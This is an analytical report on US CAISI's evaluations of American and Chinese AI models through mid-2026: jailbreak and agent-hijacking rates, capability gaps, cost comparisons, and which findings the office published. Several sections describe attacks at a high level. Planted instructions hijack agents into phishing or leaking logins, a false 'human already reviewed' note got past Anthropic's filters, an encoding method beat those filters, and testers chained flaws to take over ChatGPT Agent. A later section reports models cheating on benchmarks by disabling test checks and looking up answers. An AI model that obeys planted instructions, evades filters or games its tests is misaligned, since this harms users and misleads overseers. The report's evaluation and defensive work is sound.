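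The second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, appeared on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. It covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that their version of o1 lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. They probably skipped the safeguards tests for that reason, since customers would have learned little from a refusal rate for an unfinished version. The omission left the public with no official figures on how well o1 resisted jailbreaks.

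The National Security Agency and other federal agencies helped US AISI test o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges, including three in cryptography that no reference model solved. Otherwise it performed about as well as the reference models.

NIST's summary gives o1 36% on one British set of beginner-level hacking tasks, ten points behind the best reference model. The technical report gives both models 46%. At least one of the figures for o1 is wrong, and readers could notice the error only because the institutes published the full report as well as the summary.

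Both reports warned readers not to use the scores to rank models. For the Sonnet tests, the institutes had tuned their software to Anthropic's models, which could have lowered the scores of OpenAI's, and had ignored differences in price. They wrote that the results "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" and were not an endorsement of any system.

Around this time, the American office also published the results of a joint exercise with the British and Singaporean institutes. The three ran Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B through standard tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge, one for each subject. The exercise produced no findings about hazards. NIST said its purpose was to learn how to test jointly.

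In a more relevant study, on agent hijacking, the office tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public testing framework with simulated workplaces, travel services, Slack channels and bank accounts. NIST chose Sonnet partly because it had been among the models most resistant to hijacking in earlier AgentDojo tests.

Every model in this early work came from an American company, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to the tests of Sonnet and o1. The reports therefore can't tell us how the office would have treated a Chinese model in 2024. But they show that the office could publish, under its own name, an embarrassing safeguard finding about a closed American model within weeks of the model's release, without giving attackers a method.

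### A new name and an instruction to publish

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The administration renamed the AI Safety Institute after that speech, according to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. The Action Plan that the White House released in July does not contain the phrase "AI safety".

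The office went on testing American safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes probed several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed them. Anthropic says their key findings improved its defences. OpenAI similarly reports that CAISI and UK AISI tested its protections against biological misuse and looked for security flaws in its products. In both cases, the developer publicized the government's tests of its own model and could choose which findings to describe.

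The renamed office also has a duty to promote American industry. The mission described on NIST's current page for the center includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This duty gives the office an official reason to consider a developer's country when deciding which refusal rates to publish, even though it can still measure those rates correctly.

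*America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. One heading calls for the government to lead in evaluating national security risks in frontier models, without limiting this to foreign ones. The instruction about publication is narrower and, in NIST's words, directs CAISI to "conduct research and publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC" (China).

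The plan has no matching instruction for American models, so an official could now carry it out in full without publishing anything about their weaknesses. Anyone who wanted to publish such a finding would have to argue for it without the plan's support. Publication wasn't banned, though, and in September 2025 CAISI's leaders could still have chosen to release a report like the one on Sonnet.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

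CAISI released its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. It compared three open-weight DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and had built the private ones with universities and other federal agencies.

According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the models on its own systems instead of using their developers' services. This can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed. Whatever CAISI found in DeepSeek's models therefore came from the models themselves, and would still be present if an American company hosted them.

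The largest capability gaps were in hacking and software engineering. Ticong reports that V3.1 solved 40% of the Cybench challenges and GPT-5 solved 74%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, V3.1 scored 55% and the leading American models scored 63% to 67%.

NIST announced that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in these two fields, which readers could easily take to mean 20 percentage points. If it means 20% more than DeepSeek's total, it fits the software engineering result, since 67% is 12 points higher than 55% but represents about 22% more tasks. By the same calculation, GPT-5 solved 85% more Cybench challenges than V3.1.

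DeepSeek's models came closer to the American models in other areas. According to the technology news site iHLS, the two countries' models scored about the same on science and general knowledge, and the American models scored slightly higher in mathematics.

NIST's headline findings on security, politics and cost are mostly ratios, which say nothing about how often something happens. Ticong and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* give some of the rates behind them:

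| Test | NIST's headline | Rates in press coverage | American models in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker | Stealing login codes: R1 37%, US models 4% (Ticong). Phishing emails: V3.1 48%, leading US model 0% (Daily Security Review) | "Frontier" models |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, US models with 8% | DeepSeek 95–100%, US models 5–12% (Ticong) | "Reference" models |
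| Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many | V3.1 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, US models 2–3% (Ticong) | "Reference" models |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less than V3.1 | $65 for every $100 spent on V3.1, by simple arithmetic | GPT-5-mini only |

The press figures come from particular attacks or sets of questions, so they don't always reproduce NIST's averages.

### Hijacking

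CAISI measured hijacking by how often an agent followed a planted instruction instead of its user's. In its simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over their users' login details.

The ratio of 12 is an average, and individual attacks vary a lot. For the theft of login codes, DeepSeek's rate was 37% and the American rate was 4%, a ratio of about nine. For phishing, the rates were 48% and zero, so there is no finite ratio. If the ratio of 12 compares two average rates, the American average can't be above about 8%, because DeepSeek's can't be above 100%.

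A user needs the absolute rates more than the ratio. Suppose an American agent obeys 4% of hidden instructions and each attempt is independent. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. For a DeepSeek agent with a 37% rate, the chance reaches about 90% after five. The American agent is much safer, but I wouldn't let it read strangers' emails unsupervised while it had access to a bank account. NIST didn't mention the 4% rate, a finding about American models' safeguards, in its announcement.

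The 12-fold ratio is for R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, so the newer V3.1 must have done worse. A business that updated to V3.1 would have gained programming ability but lost some protection against hijackers.

### Jailbreaking

CAISI's jailbreaking result has good independent support. Cisco, the network equipment company, ran an automated jailbreaking method on R1 with 50 random HarmBench requests, and R1 blocked none of them. Cisco's researchers suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have damaged the model's safeguards. CAISI's results were nearly as bad. According to Just Security, a legal and policy publication, one DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online fraud, including hijacking webcams and running romance scams.

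The American figure of 8% is harder to interpret. Ten months earlier, the same office had helped publish the finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 77.8% of harmful requests on the first try. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because UK AISI used an attack tuned to Sonnet's predecessor, while CAISI used what NIST calls "a common jailbreaking technique". The requests may also have differed.

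American safeguards probably improved between the two tests. But the 8% comes from a test of a common technique, which developers know about and can train against. It therefore shows that the American models had good defences against that technique, but is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a newer or more carefully aimed one. DeepSeek's 94% is more informative, because a model that fails against a well-known jailbreak would probably fail against better ones.

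CAISI may also have contributed to the gap. It had privately helped Anthropic find weaknesses in the defences around Opus 4, which later became one of the reference models. NIST didn't name the models behind the 8% in its announcement, so Opus 4's share in it is unclear. But if a government gives some developers free testing and time to fix problems, then compares their models with those of a developer that had neither, its own help accounts for part of the difference. The American models are still safer for users, but the comparison is a poor guide to how much care each company took on its own.

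The gap matters more to a company that wants to run a customer service chatbot on DeepSeek's unmodified model than to a person set on misusing a model, who can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway. The company would have to add its own filters, and it might also use a modified version. Ticong notes that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced one called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Huawei, which has an obvious interest in the claim, claims that this version blocks nearly all common threats.

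### Political narratives

CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions, in both English and Chinese, about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. It counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims promoted by the Chinese Communist Party.

V3.1's rate was 12% in Chinese, four to six times the American models' 2% to 3%, but 5% in English, only about twice their rate. An American who read only NIST's headline of "four times as many" would probably overestimate how often the model repeats such claims in English. CAISI later enlarged its set of questions, and NIST (2025) warns that the newer scores are not directly comparable with these.

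Other researchers found the same tendency by different methods. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled version up to then. On sensitive subjects, it consistently gave template answers in the style of state media. The same version resisted hijacking best in CAISI's tests, so a model can become more secure without becoming more politically independent.

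Eric Hartford, who builds open models, isn't surprised by this. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an angry reply to the evaluation, he argues that a model trained on Chinese data will reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this isn't a security flaw. He is right about the latter, since it gives nobody access to a user's computer. But training data alone doesn't explain well why DeepSeek's control tightened from one version to the next. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* adds that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them.

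Hartford also objects that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, because American models will almost certainly do well on a test that counts only the Chinese Communist Party's claims. The result shows how often DeepSeek repeats one government's propaganda, but not whether American models favour their own government's positions.

### Cost and adoption

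In its announcement, NIST claims that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable" American ones. CAISI based this on a single pair, V3.1 and GPT-5-mini, which it compared on 13 performance benchmarks and matched by performance instead of size, as iHLS notes. That makes sense for a buyer who cares about getting the work done, but the comparison doesn't show that American models in general are cheaper.

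A model with a lower price per word can cost more to use if it needs more words to finish a job. For example, a job that takes three million words at $1 per million costs $3, while the same job done in one million words at $2 per million costs $2. Ticong reports that CAISI counted the cost of retries and other extra steps, which offset much of DeepSeek's price advantage.

Hartford complains that NIST gave no method for its cost claim, which he describes as a cost per token (the small pieces of text that models process). But the headline concerns the cost of reaching similar performance. CAISI documented at least part of how it counted tokens, since its later report on DeepSeek V4 refers readers to an appendix of the September evaluation for the definition.

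The announcement also says that DeepSeek trails in adoption but warns that its use is growing fast. Downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many different models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks. Ticong puts this about 25% above the first-month figure for the American open-weight model, presumably gpt-oss.

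### Where gpt-oss stood

The comparison with gpt-oss is the most useful for separating the effect of a model's nationality from that of its being open-weight, because gpt-oss, like DeepSeek's models, is open-weight.

Scores that NIST published in December 2025 suggest that gpt-oss was less capable than V3.1, solving 42.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks compared with V3.1's 54.8%. If so, a programmer choosing between these two downloadable models had a good reason to prefer the Chinese one, although NIST's headline about American superiority was accurate for the best closed models.

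On safeguards, gpt-oss may not narrow the gap much. Hartford calls it "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he gives no measurements. In Ticong's account, the American models complied with 5% to 12% of requests under the jailbreak CAISI chose. If gpt-oss was among them, it did far better than DeepSeek. The hijacking comparison is less certain, because NIST calls the American models in it "frontier" models and might not have meant to include gpt-oss. NIST's announcement gives no separate hijacking or jailbreaking rate for gpt-oss.

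CAISI compared DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, so Hartford's claim that it compared DeepSeek with none is wrong. His broader point, that one American open-weight model is a small sample, is stronger. He wanted the comparison to include Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral, and he expected the results to show that open models generally have fewer protections.

Cisco's test did include Llama 3.1 405B, along with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. SecurityWeek reported that R1 was the only model that failed every time. But this is weak evidence against Hartford, because it doesn't show how far R1 was from the next worst model, which could have blocked just one or two of the 50 requests.

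### "American vs. adversary AI"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a post on X, covered in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, he added that letting adversaries control AI "poses serious risks to our security".

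The measurements don't support a conclusion that broad. The only foreign models CAISI tested came from one Chinese company. Poor performance in software engineering makes a model less useful but not dangerous. The headline findings also don't concern anyone in China controlling a model that an American has downloaded. When a hijacked agent stole login details in the simulation, it was following a planted instruction, which someone in any country could plant.

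Hartford's best argument is that NIST blurs the different ways of using DeepSeek by counting downloads while warning about national security. DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to servers in China. People who run the downloaded model on their own machines send DeepSeek nothing, and those who use an American hosting company have to trust that company. Just Security, which favours restrictions on Chinese AI, also accepts that users can inspect open-weight models and run them entirely on American hardware, and that this protects them from some of the risks.

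He goes too far when he concludes that local users have nothing to worry about. His list of what NIST found covers jailbreaks, political answers, benchmark scores and cost, but leaves out agent hijacking. He suggests that readers run DeepSeek's model while monitoring their network to confirm that it sends no data. Monitoring would show whether the program secretly contacts its maker, but not how the model behaves as an agent when it reads a malicious email. That weakness is just as serious when the model runs on a user's own computer as when it runs on DeepSeek's servers.

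Hartford is also not a neutral critic. He makes "uncensored" models and believes that users should decide what a model will do, so he has less reason than a hospital or bank to see weak refusals as a fault. But his suspicion about motive doesn't depend on his views about refusals. The evaluation came from a plan to win a race, and the cabinet secretary who announced it used it to advise against buying from the competition. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* also highlighted the phrase "adversary AI".

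The 2024 reports had told readers not to treat comparisons between models as a reliable ranking or an endorsement, but NIST's 2025 announcement began with a ranking by country. CAISI's researchers made more careful claims than its publicity did. According to Daily Security Review, they described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

Hartford's remaining objection is that outsiders can't reproduce results from CAISI's private benchmarks. It makes sense to keep some questions private because, as UK AISI had already said in the Sonnet report, developers may train their models on the answers to public ones. Outsiders can still check part of the DeepSeek evaluation without CAISI's questions by downloading the same three models, applying public jailbreaks to public sets of harmful requests, and seeing whether the models fail about as often as CAISI reported. They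 can do the same with gpt-oss. For GPT-5 and Opus 4, they depend on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep offering the versions that CAISI tested, with the same safeguards.

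## October 2025 to May 2026: more reports on Chinese models, few on American ones

After the DeepSeek report of September 2025, CAISI published evaluations of two more Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Neither evaluation includes results on jailbreaking or agent hijacking. They mostly concern how far China is behind, and both include findings favorable to the Chinese developer. CAISI also kept testing American models under agreements with their developers, but its publication list includes no full report on any of them from these months.

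### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI posted a page of results on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. Kimi solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges, the same as DeepSeek's V3.1, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi also fixed 56.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, about ten points below the best American model.

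CAISI called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits the results on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit publicly catalogued software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi also beat gpt-oss on CVE-Bench by eight points. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Kimi had the highest score of all seven models, 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. The set has 58 problems, so this lead amounts to less than one problem.

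On the political test, Kimi's rate of agreement with party talking points was 7% in English and 26% in Chinese. The Chinese rate was about as high as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI found very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese speaker in California would therefore encounter the problem much more often than an American who uses Kimi in English.

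Few people had downloaded Kimi. A month after release, it had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. If CAISI chose its subjects by how many people a warning could protect, gpt-oss would have been a better choice than Kimi for a full report with jailbreaking and hijacking rates. The Kimi evaluation includes gpt-oss only for comparison with Kimi's capability scores and downloads.

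### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, came out on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model so far but about eight months behind the American frontier. These are its scores next to those of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points |
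|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
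| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

V4 trails by more than 30 points on three tests and by seven or fewer on the other six. CAISI kept the PortBench questions private, and most ARC-AGI-2 questions are private too, so developers would have had trouble training on them. The hacking score is less reliable because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest.

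DeepSeek's technical report put V4 roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI found that V4 did worse on several benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which rules out dropping tests on which V4 did well. It could still have favoured the kinds of test on which Chinese models usually do badly, since it already knew from Kimi that they were close in mathematics and behind in hacking. But a third of the benchmarks were mathematics, so CAISI clearly didn't choose only V4's weak subjects. It also checked that it was running V4 properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

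The previous September, CAISI had announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but it now called V4 "more cost efficient than other models of similar capability". CAISI looked for American models that were about as good as V4 and no more expensive per token, and found only one, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 cost less on five of the seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

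The range is wide partly because the two companies price stored and new input differently. For a million tokens of input already stored on its servers, DeepSeek charges 1.45 cents and OpenAI charges 7.5 cents. For new input, DeepSeek charges $1.74 and OpenAI 75 cents. V4 will tend to be cheaper for an agent that rereads the same files hundreds of times, but may not be for a program that reads each document once. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failures.

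A government office that only wanted to promote American AI would not have listed this among its key findings. But the evaluation is less useful as a warning to users than the one from September. A company could learn from it that V4 is cheap and fairly good at fixing bugs, but not whether an email from a stranger could hijack an agent built on it.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine the benchmark results. In an ordinary exam, two students who each answer ten questions correctly get the same mark, even if one had much harder questions. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions.

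Each model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. A model's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so under this method the stronger model's odds are better by the same factor on every task.

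CAISI converts the abilities into points resembling chess players' Elo ratings. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 has 999, V4 has 800 and GPT-5.4 mini has 749. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI says that 200 points multiply the odds by 3, so the 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 multiply them by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI equates 400 points with a factor of 10, which gives 10^(460/400), or about 14. The two rules probably describe the same scale, since a factor of 10 for 400 points is a factor of 3.16 for 200, which CAISI could have rounded to 3.

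Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, and the factor between 11 and 18.

If GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times V4's, it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. Where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 99% of the time, a difference few users would notice. Where V4 succeeds only 1% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 12% of the time.

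The scores in the table look closer than this. GPT-5.5's odds are about five times V4's on the hacking challenges and only 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. If V4 solved 99% of the easy half of a test and 1% of the hard half, it would score 50%. With 14 times V4's odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, and score 56%. Its odds on the whole test would be only about 1.3 times V4's.

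The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability in every field, which fits V4 poorly. V4 tied with GPT-5.5 on PUMaC, so a mathematician could reasonably treat the two as equals, but someone testing a company's defences could not. The 460 points are an average across both kinds of use.

To convert points to months, CAISI plots each country's best models by release date and draws a straight line through each set. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is how long ago the American line passed the Chinese line's current level.

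### Whether the gap is widening

In its text, CAISI gives the size of the lag but doesn't claim that it is growing. The Decoder inferred the growth from CAISI's chart and suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It compared the chart with a steadier index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further, stating that the US–China gap in model performance had "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. Stanford compared Arena scores, which come from users voting on which of two models gave the better answer (Fortune, 2026).

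A percentage lead in Arena scores means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores were around 1,500, a lead of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and users would prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. Users also can't easily judge which of two models would be better at breaking into a network, one of the abilities CAISI most wants to measure.

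Weighting can change the result even when everyone uses the same tests. The average gap across the nine rows of the table is about 14 points. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight when it fits its statistical model, though it doesn't average percentages. If we average the table's percentages with equal weight for each field, the three mathematics tests share one fifth of the total, the abstract puzzles get another fifth, and the average gap rises to 20 points. Neither weighting is dishonest. A hospital worried about hackers might want even more weight on the first row, while a tutoring company would want almost none.

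Adding new tests can also make a gap appear to widen. The four benchmarks that appear in both the Kimi and V4 evaluations show no clear trend. The best American model's lead over the Chinese one shrank from 10.5 points to 7 on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.6 to 3 on OTIS-AIME, but it grew from 3 to 6 on GPQA-Diamond, and on SMT a Chinese lead of 1 point became an American lead of 3. The large gaps are on tests missing from the Kimi evaluation, so those tests probably account for much of any widening in CAISI's chart. CAISI had a good reason to add harder tests, because scores on the older ones were already near the maximum, but the gap that the new tests reveal may have existed before they were added.

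An index with a maximum score can produce the opposite illusion, with scores converging even though neither model has gained on the other in ability. With the factor of 14 from before, the stronger model leads by 43 percentage points when the weaker one scores 50%, but by only 9 when the weaker one scores 90%.

The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured how much the estimated gap depends on the choice of index, using Moonshot's later model Kimi K3. The trend lines put China about 2.9 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about 6.1 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory. The second figure may change because it relies on a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that the commentator calculated.

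scaling01 prefers the Epoch index because Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand and gives 58% of them to agent tasks and short coding problems. But CAISI also set its weights by hand when it decided that five fields should count equally. Correcting for the maximum score didn't remove the rapid Chinese progress on Artificial Analysis's index either, which suggests that the selection of tests matters more than the scale. Artificial Analysis has since moved closer to CAISI's method. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* compared countries over time with a new index that also uses item response theory.

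CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is in line with an outside estimate. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Capabilities Index, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The lag in months is still less certain than CAISI's figure suggests. In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its index since January 2026, which it likens to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found about the same gap between V4 and the frontier, ranking V4 level with GPT-5. Yet Epoch's average lag is four months, half of CAISI's figure. It is fairly certain that the best Chinese models were several months behind in the spring of 2026, but CAISI's evaluation is not enough to show that they were falling further behind.

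### More than 40 completed evaluations

Four days after the V4 evaluation, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight of new models.

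The agreements also cover tests after release and other research. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, though NIST doesn't say how many tests took place there.

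Outside researchers can't repeat these tests without the developer's consent, so the lack of a CAISI report on a closed American model deprives the public of more information than the lack of one on V4 would.

NIST says in its announcement that CAISI had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* similarly says it had "run" them. Neither claims that CAISI had published them. NIST also doesn't define an evaluation, so three rounds of tests on one model may count as three evaluations.

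### What CAISI published about American models

From its renaming in June 2025 to the end of May 2026, CAISI published three evaluations of Chinese models, covering five models in all, and none devoted to an American model. This count is based on NIST's list of CAISI's publications as it stood in June 2026, plus the Kimi evaluation and the May agreements, which the list omits.

The earlier entries include the two joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the hijacking study that used Sonnet. Even if the total of more than 40 evaluations goes back to 2024 and includes both joint tests, the office has published full reports on fewer than 5% of them, and none since it became CAISI.

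American models do appear in CAISI's reports on Chinese models. In the V4 evaluation, GPT-5.5 had the highest hacking score, solving more than twice as many challenges as V4. This may be the most important number in the evaluation for someone worried about AI-assisted break-ins, but CAISI presents it as evidence that China lags. Given the earlier rule for publication, one would expect a capability finding about a domestic model to appear where it makes the model look good, as this one does.

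CAISI's researchers also published some uncomfortable findings without attributing them to a company. They searched old test records for cheating and found models looking up answers online, disabling checks in software tests and crashing servers instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Two weeks before the Kimi evaluation, NIST reported that at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench records contained a success that came from cheating. The summary gives rates by benchmark but not by model, so readers can't tell how much of the cheating, if any, came from the American models that had taken the same tests.

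The closest thing to a report on American safeguards is a three-paragraph notice from 25 September 2025. In it, CAISI (2025) announced that it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic "to identify security issues with their advanced AI systems". It described none of the issues and referred readers to the two companies' blog posts.

The office's mission has a similar imbalance. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the item on capabilities covers both American and adversary systems, but the item on security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence, including hidden backdoors, mentions only adversaries' systems. CAISI does look for vulnerabilities in American products, but as the developer's partner.

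### Who had time to fix the flaws

The companies' posts, both from 12 September 2025, are much more informative than CAISI's notice. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. CAISI's team at first thought other protections would stop an attacker from using them. The team then combined the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, using ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the research. The full attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

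CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The public learned of it from OpenAI, and only after the fix. This was good for the product's users.

Anthropic had not necessarily finished every repair when it published its account. Government testers found that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get it past early versions of the company's filters, and Anthropic patched this. They also found a way of encoding harmful conversations that worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned the filters instead of blocking that one method. Another jailbreak came from an automated system that repeatedly improved a weaker attack. Anthropic wrote that it was still using this jailbreak to strengthen its safeguards, and it left out the details that someone would need to copy the attack.

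UK AISI took part in this work and sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports of its own. When the posts appeared, it said the purpose was to help governments understand AI's risks and "to help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems".

CAISI published its notice five days before the DeepSeek evaluation, which reported a 12-fold hijacking ratio. CAISI had also recently hijacked ChatGPT Agent, a leading American agent, in about half its attempts. The two results are compatible, because the attack on ChatGPT Agent took a team of specialists and depended on software flaws that no longer existed. But the government's announcements that week included a hijacking ratio for DeepSeek and nothing specific about ChatGPT Agent.

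Neither the Kimi nor the V4 evaluation mentions advance notice to the developer. CAISI may have contacted Moonshot or DeepSeek privately, but there is no public sign that it offered them anything like the early warnings, regular testing and time for repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic received. This hardly matters for these two evaluations, because a low hacking score is not a flaw that needs urgent repair. It matters more for the September 2025 report, which exposed weak safeguards. With a few weeks' notice, DeepSeek could at least have added filters to its own app or released a better-protected version before the report came out.

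## June to August 2026: an order to stop publishing, then a public report on Kimi K3

On 2 June 2026, a month after CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide how capable a model must be to need special handling. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI still published an evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with UK AISI on 23 July.

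### What the order makes secret

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities within 60 days, by 1 August. The process must include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for telling the public.

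They must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are still building will count as covered. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

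The government's access comes with "nondisclosure requirements", though the order does not specify their terms. If the government publishes nothing about a model that a developer shares this way, a contract forbidding publication is therefore a more likely reason than it was under CAISI's earlier agreements.

The order never mentions CAISI or what it may publish. It refers to NIST, CAISI's parent institute, only by listing its director among several officials to consult. The order also doesn't distinguish American models from foreign ones. The secret process covers only cyber capabilities, so it gives no reason to withhold findings on hijacking or propaganda.

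### The instruction to CAISI

The Journal's story of 9 June, which Hindustan Times also carried, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Journal cited unnamed sources. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

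CAISI went on testing models and working with other agencies, so the halt mainly affected what outsiders could learn.

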